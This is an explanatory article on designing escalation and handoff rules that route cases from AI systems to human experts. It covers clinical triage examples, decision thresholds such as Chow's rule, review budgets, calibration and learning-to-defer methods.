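# Designing escalation and handoff rules between AI systems and human experts

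## What does a handoff rule decide?

A handoff rule determines which cases an AI system settles itself and which go to a person. Systems that answer patients' messages, screen payments or moderate online posts all need such a rule because some cases require knowledge or authority they lack. A handoff is the transfer of a case, with its information and the responsibility for it, from the AI system to a person. Escalation is a broader term for moving a case to anyone with more authority or expertise, whether the sender is a machine or a junior colleague. Deferral is the model's own decision to leave a case to an expert.

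*A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French et al., 2025) describes an automated agent at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania that exchanged text messages with patients, day and night, for six weeks after they gave birth. If a patient asks whether nipple pain during feeding is normal, the agent replies with a matching answer from a bank that clinicians have reviewed. If she writes that her leg is swollen, a separate algorithm asks about warning signs, because swelling is common after birth but can also be a sign of a blood clot. The service can also alert a clinician.

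Hospitals are extending such systems to phone lines. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is bringing an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations.

### The parts of a rule

The trigger is the condition that sends a case to a person. Often it is a threshold, the score at which the system hands a case over instead of settling it. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that call on people, has the agent ask for help when its confidence in its next action falls below a fixed threshold. The agent also asks for help before any irreversible action, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, and when it gets stuck in a loop or uses up its allotted reasoning steps. These additional conditions are hard triggers, meaning that they force escalation regardless of the overall score.

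Designers can also write triggers in ordinary language. The prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) requires a language model to rate a patient's message by its most severe signal and to escalate sooner for infants, elderly people, pregnant women and patients with weak immune systems. If a message could fit either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the model must choose the higher one. It must also flag messages that contain too little information to judge, which separates them from messages that are not urgent.

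In the Pennsylvania service, a patient could text "TEXT ME" if the agent had not dealt with her concern, and a member of the team would then review the conversation. This covers failures that no confidence score can detect, where the agent assigns high confidence to an answer that didn't help her.

A handoff rule also decides who receives the case. The recipient needs both the competence and the authority to settle it, because sending it to someone who lacks either only adds a step. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* explains that in primary care, medical assistants or care coordinators typically read patients' messages before a physician does. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes a cancer clinic that made one nurse responsible for the whole inbox. A nurse there complained that many of the messages were ones "we can't address", though the nurses had to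 deal with all of them.

The recipient also needs information, and laboratory medicine has a well-developed practice for providing it without AI. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) gives the advice of Britain's Royal College of Pathologists on which results a laboratory should communicate urgently. It suggests doing so when an adult's blood potassium is 2.5 millimoles per litre or below, or 6.5 or above. Staff first rule out a spoiled sample, and a clinic can agree on a higher limit for patients with known kidney disease. The caller then gives the patient's identity, the result with its units, the time of the request, any relevant history, and a telephone number if the patient is at home.

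An AI agent that stops halfway through a task has more to pass on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that it pass on the original goal word for word, what it tried and what failed, the condition that triggered the escalation and the evidence for it, and a saved state from which the work can resume. The agent may also suggest next steps if it labels them as suggestions.

Passing on information does not guarantee that anyone has taken it in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines customer-service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that give the human representative the conversation history or a summary of it. None of the three handover mechanisms checks whether the representative has understood it. Hospital laboratories have long used an easy test for this. Under MU Health's laboratory policy, *Reporting Critical Values and Significant findings*,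 staff record that the recipient read the result back to them.

A rule also needs a time limit, which should depend on how quickly harm can develop. Croal and Godber give laboratories two hours for the most pressing results and 24 hours for some that turn up outside working hours. In *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program*, a programme texted patients after they left hospital, and if a patient reported a need, the practice called within one business day. The Pennsylvania team varied the channel with the urgency, sending some alerts by email and the most critical by text message.

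A handoff rule also decides what happens if nobody responds. MU Health's laboratory staff wait 25 minutes and then call the House Manager. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain for older people living in poverty, whose homes the researchers fitted with motion sensors. When a resident's routine changed unusually, the system sent the resident an email and then a text message. After that it contacted a relative or friend, then a community health worker, and finally a nurse. Alerts went out only during business hours, so an alert about a change on Saturday was sent at nine on Monday. The researchers told residents plainly that the system was not for emergencies, which it could not have handled with such a delay.

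Shahid, Suttie and Black's (2026) *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for shared work between people and AI agents, requires records to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout or a crash. Otherwise a supervisor who finds no answer on file cannot tell whether the agent declined the case as too hard or stopped working.

The last part is how the outcome returns to the system. Croal and Godber want electronic alerts to report back whether the recipient has received, read, understood and even acted on them. The Pennsylvania team noticed that many patients were asking about the umbilical cord in the first week, so they programmed the agent to send advice on it then, before anyone asked. Shahid and colleagues want every human correction stored with the exact change and the reason for it, but they warn against treating corrections as the truth, since reviewers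 can be rushed, biased or inconsistent. A record of corrections also leaves out cases that the AI settles wrongly and nobody complains about, which are found only if someone checks a sample of the settled cases.

### Three roles for the expert

How a handoff rule can fail depends partly on what the expert does after the handoff. The expert may take over the case, which Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) call delegation in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Their example is online content moderation, where a model removes posts that plainly break the rules and a person judges the ambiguous ones. The person may do better than the model because she knows things it cannot observe, as when a doctor has looked after the same patient for years.

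In other systems the expert decides every case with the AI's advice in view. A radiologist who consults software while reading a scan works this way. So do the triage nurses in Duke's endocrine clinics, where, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), an AI system labels each incoming message with a predicted category that the nurse can see before she opens it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) puts the contrast with delegation in terms of what the designer is handing out. Delegation allocates the authority to decide, whereas with advice the authority stays with the person and the designer chooses only what information she sees. (Nalisnick and colleagues also describe systems that merge a human and a machine prediction by formula, but in those nobody hands a case to anybody.)

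The expert may also watch while the AI acts, with the power to stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "gate", without whom the system produces no decision, from a human "switch", who can change or block a decision that would otherwise go ahead. The two differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If a payment needs an employee's approval, it isn't made while she is at lunch, but if she only has ten minutes to veto it, it goes through without her. Replacing approval with a veto window therefore reverses the default, although the employee's screen may look much the same.

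Timing also limits this role. The Pennsylvania team checked the platform at least once a day while testing their agent on a first group of patients. The agent had already replied by then, so a check could lead to a follow-up message or a better answer next time, but it could not stop a bad reply from being sent. Baum and Laux call such delayed review asynchronous.

European law requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar, under the AI Act's provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). But Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without thinking is formally a gate but provides no oversight.

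### Measuring a rule

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, such as an 80% chance that a message is routine. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 messages an 80% chance of being routine and about 80 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful for handoffs. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases, where the stated probability must match the average frequency within each group. The weakest version puts all cases into a single group. If 5% of messages are urgent, a model that gives every message a 5% chance of being urgent passes that test perfectly but doesn't help choose which ones a nurse should read.

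The other measures come from counting cases. Take an invented clinic that receives 1,000 messages, 50 of which need a nurse:

| | Handed to a nurse | Settled by the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a nurse | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not need a nurse | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

- **Coverage** is the share of cases that the AI settles without an expert: 860 of 1,000, or 86%.
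- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases needing an expert that reach one: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of the remaining cases that the AI rightly keeps: 855 of 950, also 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that turn out to be real: 45 of 140, or about 32%.

Coverage means little without the error rate among the cases the AI keeps, so *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines the two as a pair. In the invented clinic, the AI wrongly settles 5 of the 860 messages it keeps, an error rate of 0.6%, but those five are a tenth of all the patients who needed a nurse.

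Positive predictive value depends on how common urgent messages are. A rule that is right about 90% of urgent messages and 90% of routine ones still sends the nurse two false alarms for every real case, because routine messages are much more common. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages needed a nurse, the same sensitivity and specificity would give her 9 real cases among 108 flagged messages, a positive predictive value of about 8%.

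### Too few handoffs and too many

The five missed messages are a reason to hand over more. Suppose the clinic lowers its threshold, so that a weaker suspicion is enough to involve the nurse. Sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 70%. The nurse now sees 49 of the 50 urgent messages, four more than before, but she must read 334 messages instead of 140. Coverage drops to about 67%.

Whether patients benefit depends on how carefully she reads. If she gives each message the same care as before, four more people get help in time. If the longer queue makes her overlook five of the 49, the clinic catches fewer urgent messages than it did under the stricter threshold. The central difficulty in designing a handoff rule is that too few handoffs let the machine's errors through, while too many use up the attention the expert needs to catch them.

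Automation bias and alert fatigue make the problem worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a nurse may accept the label "routine" on a message that describes chest pain. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when many of them prove false or unimportant, and it may lead a nurse to skim past the label "urgent".

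Designers usually favour more handoffs where a missed case could badly harm someone. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that a medical group in southern California built a tool to sort patients' messages and deliberately let it raise more false alarms about serious symptoms such as shortness of breath. The group accepted worse scores on conventional performance measures because of a judgement that an unnecessary review by a clinician does less harm than delayed care in an emergency. The size of that difference determines where the threshold belongs.

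Others try to save attention without moving the threshold. Fritz and colleagues merged some overlapping alerts, so that a restless night and a changed sleep routine on the same date produced one notice, and suppressed repeat alerts of the same type for a week. Croal and Godber tell laboratories to negotiate their triggers with each clinical area, partly so that urgent calls don't overwhelm the people who make and receive them. Suppressing repeats is risky because the second alert in a week may be the important one.

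For the same reason, the number of handoffs is a poor measure of a rule. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that a deferral rate leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. According to Hughes, Duke's pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Anyone judging that rule would also want to know how many of the diverted callers needed a nurse and how long those callers waited for one.

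## When is a case worth handing to an expert?

A handoff is worth making when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the expert's time. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation applied this reasoning to machines that read printed characters, some too worn or smudged to recognise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) gave each outcome a cost in advance and derived the system with the lowest expected cost, allowing the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. Chow returned to the problem in 1970, and the resulting rule for when to reject is now called Chow's rule.

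### With a perfect expert

The rule uses three numbers. The error cost, L, is the harm done by a wrong decision. The review cost, c, is the price of an expert review, in the same unit as L. The probability that the AI is right about the case is p.

If the AI settles the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If the case goes to an expert who never errs, the cost is c. Handing over is cheaper when c is less than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to:

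p < 1 − c/L

Suppose an error costs 20 and a review costs 1. The AI should then escalate a case when its confidence is below 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. At a confidence of 0.90, the expected error cost is 2, so the case is worth reviewing. At 0.97, the expected error cost is only 0.6, so the AI should settle the case itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided that the costs are known and fixed and the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

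Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an error cost of 200 and a review cost of 10 give the same threshold. If the error cost rises to 100 while a review still costs 1, the threshold moves to 0.99. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes from this that a system is badly built if nobody can change its escalation threshold when the stakes change. One system may also need several thresholds. On an invoice, a wrong digit in the bank account number does more harm than a misspelt street name, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that a single confidence threshold is generally not the best choice for fields whose errors have different consequences.

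### With an expert who makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case and does not account for what happens to the case afterwards. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) distinguish deferral from rejection on this point, because deferral adds the expert's expected loss to the calculation.

Let e be the probability that the expert gets this case wrong. A review now costs c plus e × L, because some errors survive it. Handing over is cheaper when c + e × L is less than (1 − p) × L, or:

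p < 1 − e − c/L

The threshold falls by the expert's error rate. With the same costs as before and an expert who errs on 10% of such cases, it drops from 0.95 to 0.85. If the threshold is zero or less, such as when an error costs no more than a review, review is not worthwhile however unsure the AI is.

The expert's error rate belongs to the individual case, which can reverse the order in which cases deserve attention:

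| AI's chance of being right | Expert's error rate | Cost if the AI settles it | Cost if the expert reviews it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 2 | 1 | Hand over |
| 0.90 | 10% | 2 | 3 | Settle |
| 0.80 | 10% | 4 | 3 | Hand over |
| 0.70 | 30% | 6 | 7 | Settle |
| 0.90 | 1% | 2 | 1.2 | Hand over |

In the last two rows, the AI should keep the case it is less sure of, because the expert also finds that case hard and a review would remove too few errors to be worthwhile.

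Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied the same question for cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. They found that a threshold on the first model's confidence does as well as the best possible rule if the second model's error rate is the same on every case. It can do badly if the second model is a specialist that is excellent on some cases and close to guessing on others. It also needlessly passes on cases where the recorded answers are unreliable, since low confidence there doesn't mean that the second model would do better. A designer with data on an expert's past decisions can train a model to predict who will do better on each case, an approach called learning to defer.

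An expert's reliability can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) replaces the fixed error rate with a separate rate for each moment. If a reviewer's error rate rises from 10% to 15% over a shift, the threshold in the example should fall from 0.85 to 0.80, so the system hands over fewer cases as the reviewer tires.

### When there are more cases than reviews

Suppose 250 cases a day fall below the threshold of 0.85, but the experts can review only 100. They should take the cases where a review saves the most. Each review saves the expected cost of letting the AI settle the case minus the expected cost of reviewing it, which is (1 − p − e) × L − c. If the expert errs 10% of the time on every case, reviewing the cases with the lowest confidence saves the most, so the experts should take the 100 lowest.

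If the last case admitted has a confidence of 0.70, reviewing it saves (0.30 − 0.10) × 20 − 1 = 3. The next case in line has nearly the same confidence, so one more review slot would also save about 3 after the cost of the review. The manager can compare this figure with the cost of overtime. Each further slot is worth less, and reviewing the last of the 250 cases saves almost nothing. If the 150 cases left out are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.85, reviewing them would save 1.5 each on average, or 225 a day.

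The limit therefore acts as a surcharge. Reviews that cost 1 in staff time have to be rationed as if they cost 4, and putting 4 into the formula gives 1 − 0.10 − 4/20, or 0.70, the observed cut-off. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove the general result. For any fixed model and any cap on the share of human cases, the best policy hands over the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than some cut-off t. Writing d for that difference and b for the share of cases that experts can take, t is the value, zero or above, that minimises:

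t × b + the average of max(d − t, 0)

The first term is the total for all the expert slots, counting t for each. The second is the total gain above t from the cases handed over. At the minimum, t is just high enough that a share b of the cases gain at least t. In the example, t is 4, with 1 for the review and 3 for the scarcity of slots. If the experts have room for every case they would handle better, t is zero.

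Enforcing a cap on deferrals by applying a fixed penalty to each one can fail when every case would benefit equally from deferral. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which the penalty leads the system to defer nothing, although deferring as many cases as the cap allows would do better. Because the cases are tied, the system defers either all of them or none, and the designer needs a further rule, such as a lottery, to fill the available slots.

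The added penalty for sending a case to an expert also changes from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace a fixed penalty for each review with one that includes the extra waiting a new case imposes on later ones. Their threshold for deferring depends on the current backlog, and when the queue is full, no more cases can go to the expert. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the same idea to several AI agents that share one human, and recommends that a central system charge for each question according to the attention it uses.

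### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far we have treated all errors as equally harmful. When a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the threshold for handing a case to an expert should depend on which of the two the AI would be making if it were wrong.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assigns penalties of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is perfect, a case that the AI would label negative should go to review when the chance of error exceeds 1/100, and a case it would label positive should go when that chance exceeds 1/3. For the clinic's messages, this means the AI treats a message as routine if its probability of being urgent is below 1%, treats it as urgent if the probability is above about 67%, and hands over everything in between. The AI therefore hands over a message it is 98% sure is routine, but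 not one it is 70% sure is urgent.

The middle zone shrinks as reviews become more expensive. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that it disappears above a certain review cost. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 3, that review cost is (100 × 3)/(100 + 3), or about 2.9. Above it, the cheapest policy is to skip human review and have the AI treat a message as urgent whenever the chance that it is urgent exceeds about 3%.

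A reviewer's mistakes matter more when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, because some of the mistakes will be misses. Suppose missing an urgent message counts as a loss of 100, treating a routine one as urgent counts as 3, and a review counts as 1. If a message has a 30% chance of being urgent, calling it routine has an expected loss of 30. Sending it to a reviewer who errs 10% of the time in either direction has an expected loss of about 4.2, which is 1 for the review plus a tenth of (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 3). Treating it as urgent without review has an expected loss of only 0.7 × 3, or 2.1. A cautious automatic response that does little harm, such as telling the patient to come in, can therefore be better than a handoff.

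When the review budget is limited, the designer has to choose both edges of the review zone together. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) considers every pair of thresholds that keeps the expected number of reviews within the budget and chooses the pair that performs best, so the zone need not be centred on 50%.

### Overconfidence moves the threshold

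All these formulas use the true probability that the AI is right, but the system has only the AI's stated confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if this confidence is always too high by the same amount, the effective threshold falls by that amount. The AI then settles cases that it should hand over.

In the example with the fallible expert, the threshold is 0.85. An AI that overstates its confidence by 0.10 keeps cases with a true probability of being right between 0.75 and 0.85, which it should hand over. At 0.75, settling the case costs 5 and review costs 3. An AI that understates its confidence by 0.10 hands over cases between 0.85 and 0.95, which it should settle. At 0.95, settling costs 1 and review still costs 3. Either error therefore adds at most 2 to the cost of a case. Which bias is worse overall depends on how many cases lie in each band, and many systems have most of their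 cases at the confident end. Overconfidence was the more common fault among the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

Once a constant bias is measured, the designer can easily correct it by subtracting 0.10 from the stated confidence or raising the nominal threshold to 0.95. Bias that differs between kinds of case is harder to correct because no single adjustment fits them all. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

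Errors in confidence do no harm if they leave the case on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.8 threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Designers can therefore focus on measuring calibration near the threshold.

The confidence score used to decide whether to escalate a case needs to cover the whole case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that well-calibrated scores for small pieces of text don't automatically yield a calibrated probability for a whole document. If an invoice has ten fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, the whole invoice has only about a 90% chance of being right, which is below a 95% threshold that every field would pass.

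### Setting the threshold from past cases

A designer sets the threshold using validation data, which are past cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe two common procedures in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. Both start from a score that is higher when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. A designer with no limit on reviews can try a series of thresholds and keep the one that gives the combined system the highest accuracy. A designer with a target coverage, meaning the share of cases the model handles itself, sets the threshold at the matching percentile of the validation scores. For 86% coverage, the threshold is the 86th percentile, and the 14% of cases with the highest scores go to the expert.

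A third approach sets a maximum error rate for the cases the AI settles, then maximizes coverage, the share of cases it settles. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers only some cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that fixing a review cost, an error rate or a coverage always leads to the same kind of rule, differing only in its threshold. The system hands over cases whose expected loss is above the threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random which cases exactly at the threshold to hand over.

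Their result also shows that a target error rate allows the case at the handoff line to be considerably riskier than the target, because the target applies to the average of the settled cases. A clinic that wants at most 2% errors among settled messages can settle some with a 6% risk of error, as long as enough very safe ones bring the average down. A cost-based rule would judge the 6% message without regard to the others.

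An error rate of 2% on the validation data doesn't guarantee 2% in future, because the sample may have been lucky. If the AI settled 300 validation cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Methods that guarantee an error rate in selective prediction therefore calculate an upper limit on the true rate for each threshold and choose one whose limit meets the target. The calculation must allow for the number of thresholds tried, because the best of many thresholds will look better than it is.

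Conformal risk control instead chooses the threshold to guarantee that the expected loss on the next case stays within a set limit. The loss must have a maximum and must never increase as the rule becomes more cautious. A loss of 1 when the AI settles a case wrongly and 0 otherwise qualifies, since raising the threshold never adds wrongly settled cases. With 999 validation cases and a limit of 2%, the designer picks the lowest threshold at which the AI settles no more than 19 of them wrongly. The method adds one imaginary failure to allow for the unseen case, which makes 20 in 1,000. The guarantee covers wrongly settled cases as a share of all cases, so if the AI settles only half of them, 2% of the total may be 4% of those it settles.

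Meeting such a guarantee may take more reviews than it is worth. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) examines a conformal classifier that outputs a set of possible labels and hands over any case whose set doesn't contain exactly one label. It derives the review cost at which this method and an ordinary cost-based threshold without review have the same total cost. Suppose the conformal method reduces the average cost of automated errors from 0.50 to 0.20 per case and hands over 15% of cases. It then lowers the total cost only if a review costs less than 0.30/0.15, or 2.

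Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases come from the same source as the validation cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for rejecting a case. A case may be ambiguous, because the information fits more than one answer, or novel, because it is unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers learn to tell one label from another but not how common an input is, so their confidence can reveal ambiguity but not novelty. A broken sensor or a new illness can produce a case that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, and if the validation data contained nothing similar, the guarantee doesn't cover it. A separate detector that compares each case with the training data can catch some of these cases and serve as a hard trigger.

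The guarantees also hold only on average. An overall error rate of 2% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of patients and 11% for the rest, who may be the patients writing in a second language. Setting a separate threshold for each group addresses this if every group has enough validation cases.

A system can also learn its threshold while it operates, but it gets expert answers only for the cases it hands over. Saketos and colleagues point out that if the AI gets a few lucky results at one confidence level, the system may stop handing over such cases and never get the expert answers that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy at each level. This favours handing cases over until enough expert answers have come back, but the algorithm holds off when the queue is long.

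### Errors that nobody wants to price

One objection is that errors in medicine or law have no price, because a missed cancer or a wrongful eviction can't be equated with some number of minutes of an expert's time. Franc and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They note that the cost of rejection is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, and they treat this as a reason to specify an error rate or a coverage instead.

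That avoids stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the resulting threshold still implies a ratio. Medical statisticians use this ratio in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a test helps patients. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20%, he is indifferent between a one in five chance of a missed cancer and a four in five chance of an unnecessary biopsy, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, a threshold of p implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports results for heart patients at thresholds from 5%, where one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, to 30%, where it is as bad as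 slightly more than two.

The same arithmetic applies to a handoff. If the expert is always right, a hospital that hands over every case below 90% confidence is treating an error as equal to 10 reviews. At 99%, it would be 100 reviews. The invented clinic from the previous section considered lowering its threshold for suspicion, which would have caught 4 more urgent messages and given the nurse 190 more that didn't need her. If she reads them all with the same care, the change is worth making only if missing an urgent message is worse than 47.5 unnecessary readings. A doctor who can't put a value on a missed blood clot may still be able to make that comparison.

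The reply is correct but incomplete, because a cut-off can imply a trade-off that nobody chose. The rationed system above had a cut-off of 0.70. Someone who inferred the managers' trade-off from it without knowing about the staff shortage would conclude that an error was worth 5 reviews, when the managers valued it at 20. The difference is due entirely to the shortage. The arithmetic also doesn't settle whose trade-off to use. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, whereas a system with one threshold applies the same trade-off to everyone.

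Some people would refuse to trade errors against expert time and would treat the error cost as unlimited. Then c/L shrinks to zero and the threshold becomes 1 − e, which is 0.90 for an expert who errs on 10% of cases. Even then, the AI should keep the cases on which it is more reliable than the expert.

People who disagree about the cost of review as a share of the loss it prevents can compare rules across the whole range of possible values. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) does this for systems that combine two reports on whether an answer is faulty, plotting each rule's avoidable expense against that share. If one rule is cheaper throughout the range that people consider reasonable, they can adopt it without resolving the disagreement. Using the true probability of a fault gives the lowest expense at every value, so better estimates of that probability are worth having whatever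 an error costs.

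## How can a model learn which cases an expert would handle better?

A model can learn this from past cases that record the information available, the correct answer and the answer the expert gave. The formulas in the previous section used the expert's error rate on each case, which designers rarely know in advance. In an approach called learning to defer, they estimate it from these records.

As the previous section showed, low confidence alone isn't enough reason to hand over a case, because the expert may find it hard too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take over is even worse at recognising them, patients do better when the model decides despite its low confidence.

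### The loss and the best rule

A learned system has two parts. The classifier, h, gives an answer. The rejector, r, decides whether to defer: if r = 0 the classifier's answer stands, and if r = 1 the expert's answer, m, replaces it. The loss on one case is:

(1 − r) × wrong(h) + r × wrong(m)

Here wrong(h) is 1 if the classifier's answer is incorrect and 0 otherwise, and wrong(m) is the same for the expert. The average of this expression over all cases is the error rate of the whole system. A mistake by the classifier doesn't add to that rate if the case goes to the expert.

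Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove which classifier and rejector make this average as small as possible. The classifier should give the most probable answer, and the rejector should defer when:

chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the most probable answer is right

Both chances are for the case at hand. This is the earlier rule for a fallible expert with the review cost set to zero. With a positive review cost, the expert must be better by some margin. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is equally reliable on every case.

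When an expert does better than the classifier because she has information it lacks, the rejector has to learn which cases that information helps her with, without having access to it.

### A loss that a computer can minimise

Training changes a neural network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The system's error rate gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no decision, and when it does alter one, the error count jumps. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) that minimising the error rate directly is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means no known method can do it efficiently in general.

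Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the error rate. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the rule with the lowest error rate, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

Madras and colleagues trained the rejector to output a probability of deferring, which they used to weight the classifier's loss against the expert's. In one test, the system predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend. The expert was a second model with some extra information, and the researchers flipped its decisions with 30% probability for defendants of below-average age. This expert was less accurate overall than the classifier, yet the best combinations of the two outperformed either alone. The system had learned to defer more often on older defendants, for whom the expert was reliable.

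Mozannar and Sontag showed that this kind of loss, extended to several classes, is not consistent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it produced a system that never deferred. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so deferring never seemed worthwhile.

Their own surrogate treats deferral as one more class. The network gives a score to each possible answer and one to deferral. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares, q, that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. The system then does whatever has the largest share. The loss on a training case with correct answer y is:

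−log q(y) − right(m) × log q(defer)

The first term is the ordinary classifier training loss, which shrinks as the correct answer's share grows. The second term shrinks as deferral's share grows, but it applies only when the expert was right, because right(m) is otherwise 0.

Suppose the clinic's messages fall into three classes: routine, soon and urgent. For a message whose correct class is "soon", the network currently gives shares of 0.40 to routine, 0.20 to soon, 0.10 to urgent and 0.30 to deferral. If the nurse classified the message correctly, the loss is −log 0.20 − log 0.30, or about 2.8, and the next training step raises the scores for both "soon" and deferral. If she got it wrong, the loss is only −log 0.20, and the step raises the score for "soon" and lowers the other three, including deferral, because the shares must sum to 1.

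Over many similar messages, these opposing steps settle into a balance. Say that 50% of such messages are routine, 30% soon and 20% urgent. Mozannar and Sontag's proof shows that each share ends up as the corresponding chance divided by 1 plus the expert's chance of being right:

| | Actual chance | Share if the nurse is right 80% of the time | Share if she is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
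| Routine | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Soon | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Urgent | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Defer | | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Every share in a column has the same divisor, so comparing 0.44 with 0.28 gives the same result as comparing the nurse's 80% with the classifier's 50%. The system defers to a nurse who is right 80% of the time and handles the message itself if the nurse is right only 40% of the time.

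### Joint training or an added rejector

In one-stage training, the designer uses the surrogate to train the classifier and the part that allocates cases at the same time. In two-stage training, the classifier is already finished, and the designer trains only the part that allocates cases.

The argument for training the classifier and rejector together in one stage is that a classifier with limited capacity shouldn't use it on cases that the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, one of which the expert always gets right, and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between classes. Trained alone on all the cases, the classifier fits neither group well, but when trained with the rejector, it can ignore the expert's group and fit the other one well.

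The researchers compared joint training with a two-stage method, which trained one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then went with the more confident. In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training beat the two-stage method by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only after the researchers changed the surrogate to ignore the classifier's mistakes wherever the expert was right. With the original surrogate, it did no better. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that any such reweighting gives up the guarantee of consistency.

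With real images and text, the advantage of joint training depended on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, joint training was about 1 percentage point more accurate than the two-stage method with the full training set, but with only 2,000 training images it reached 70.1% against 62.3%. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, with an expert who was less reliable on one dialect, joint training reached 92.9% and the two-stage method 92.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

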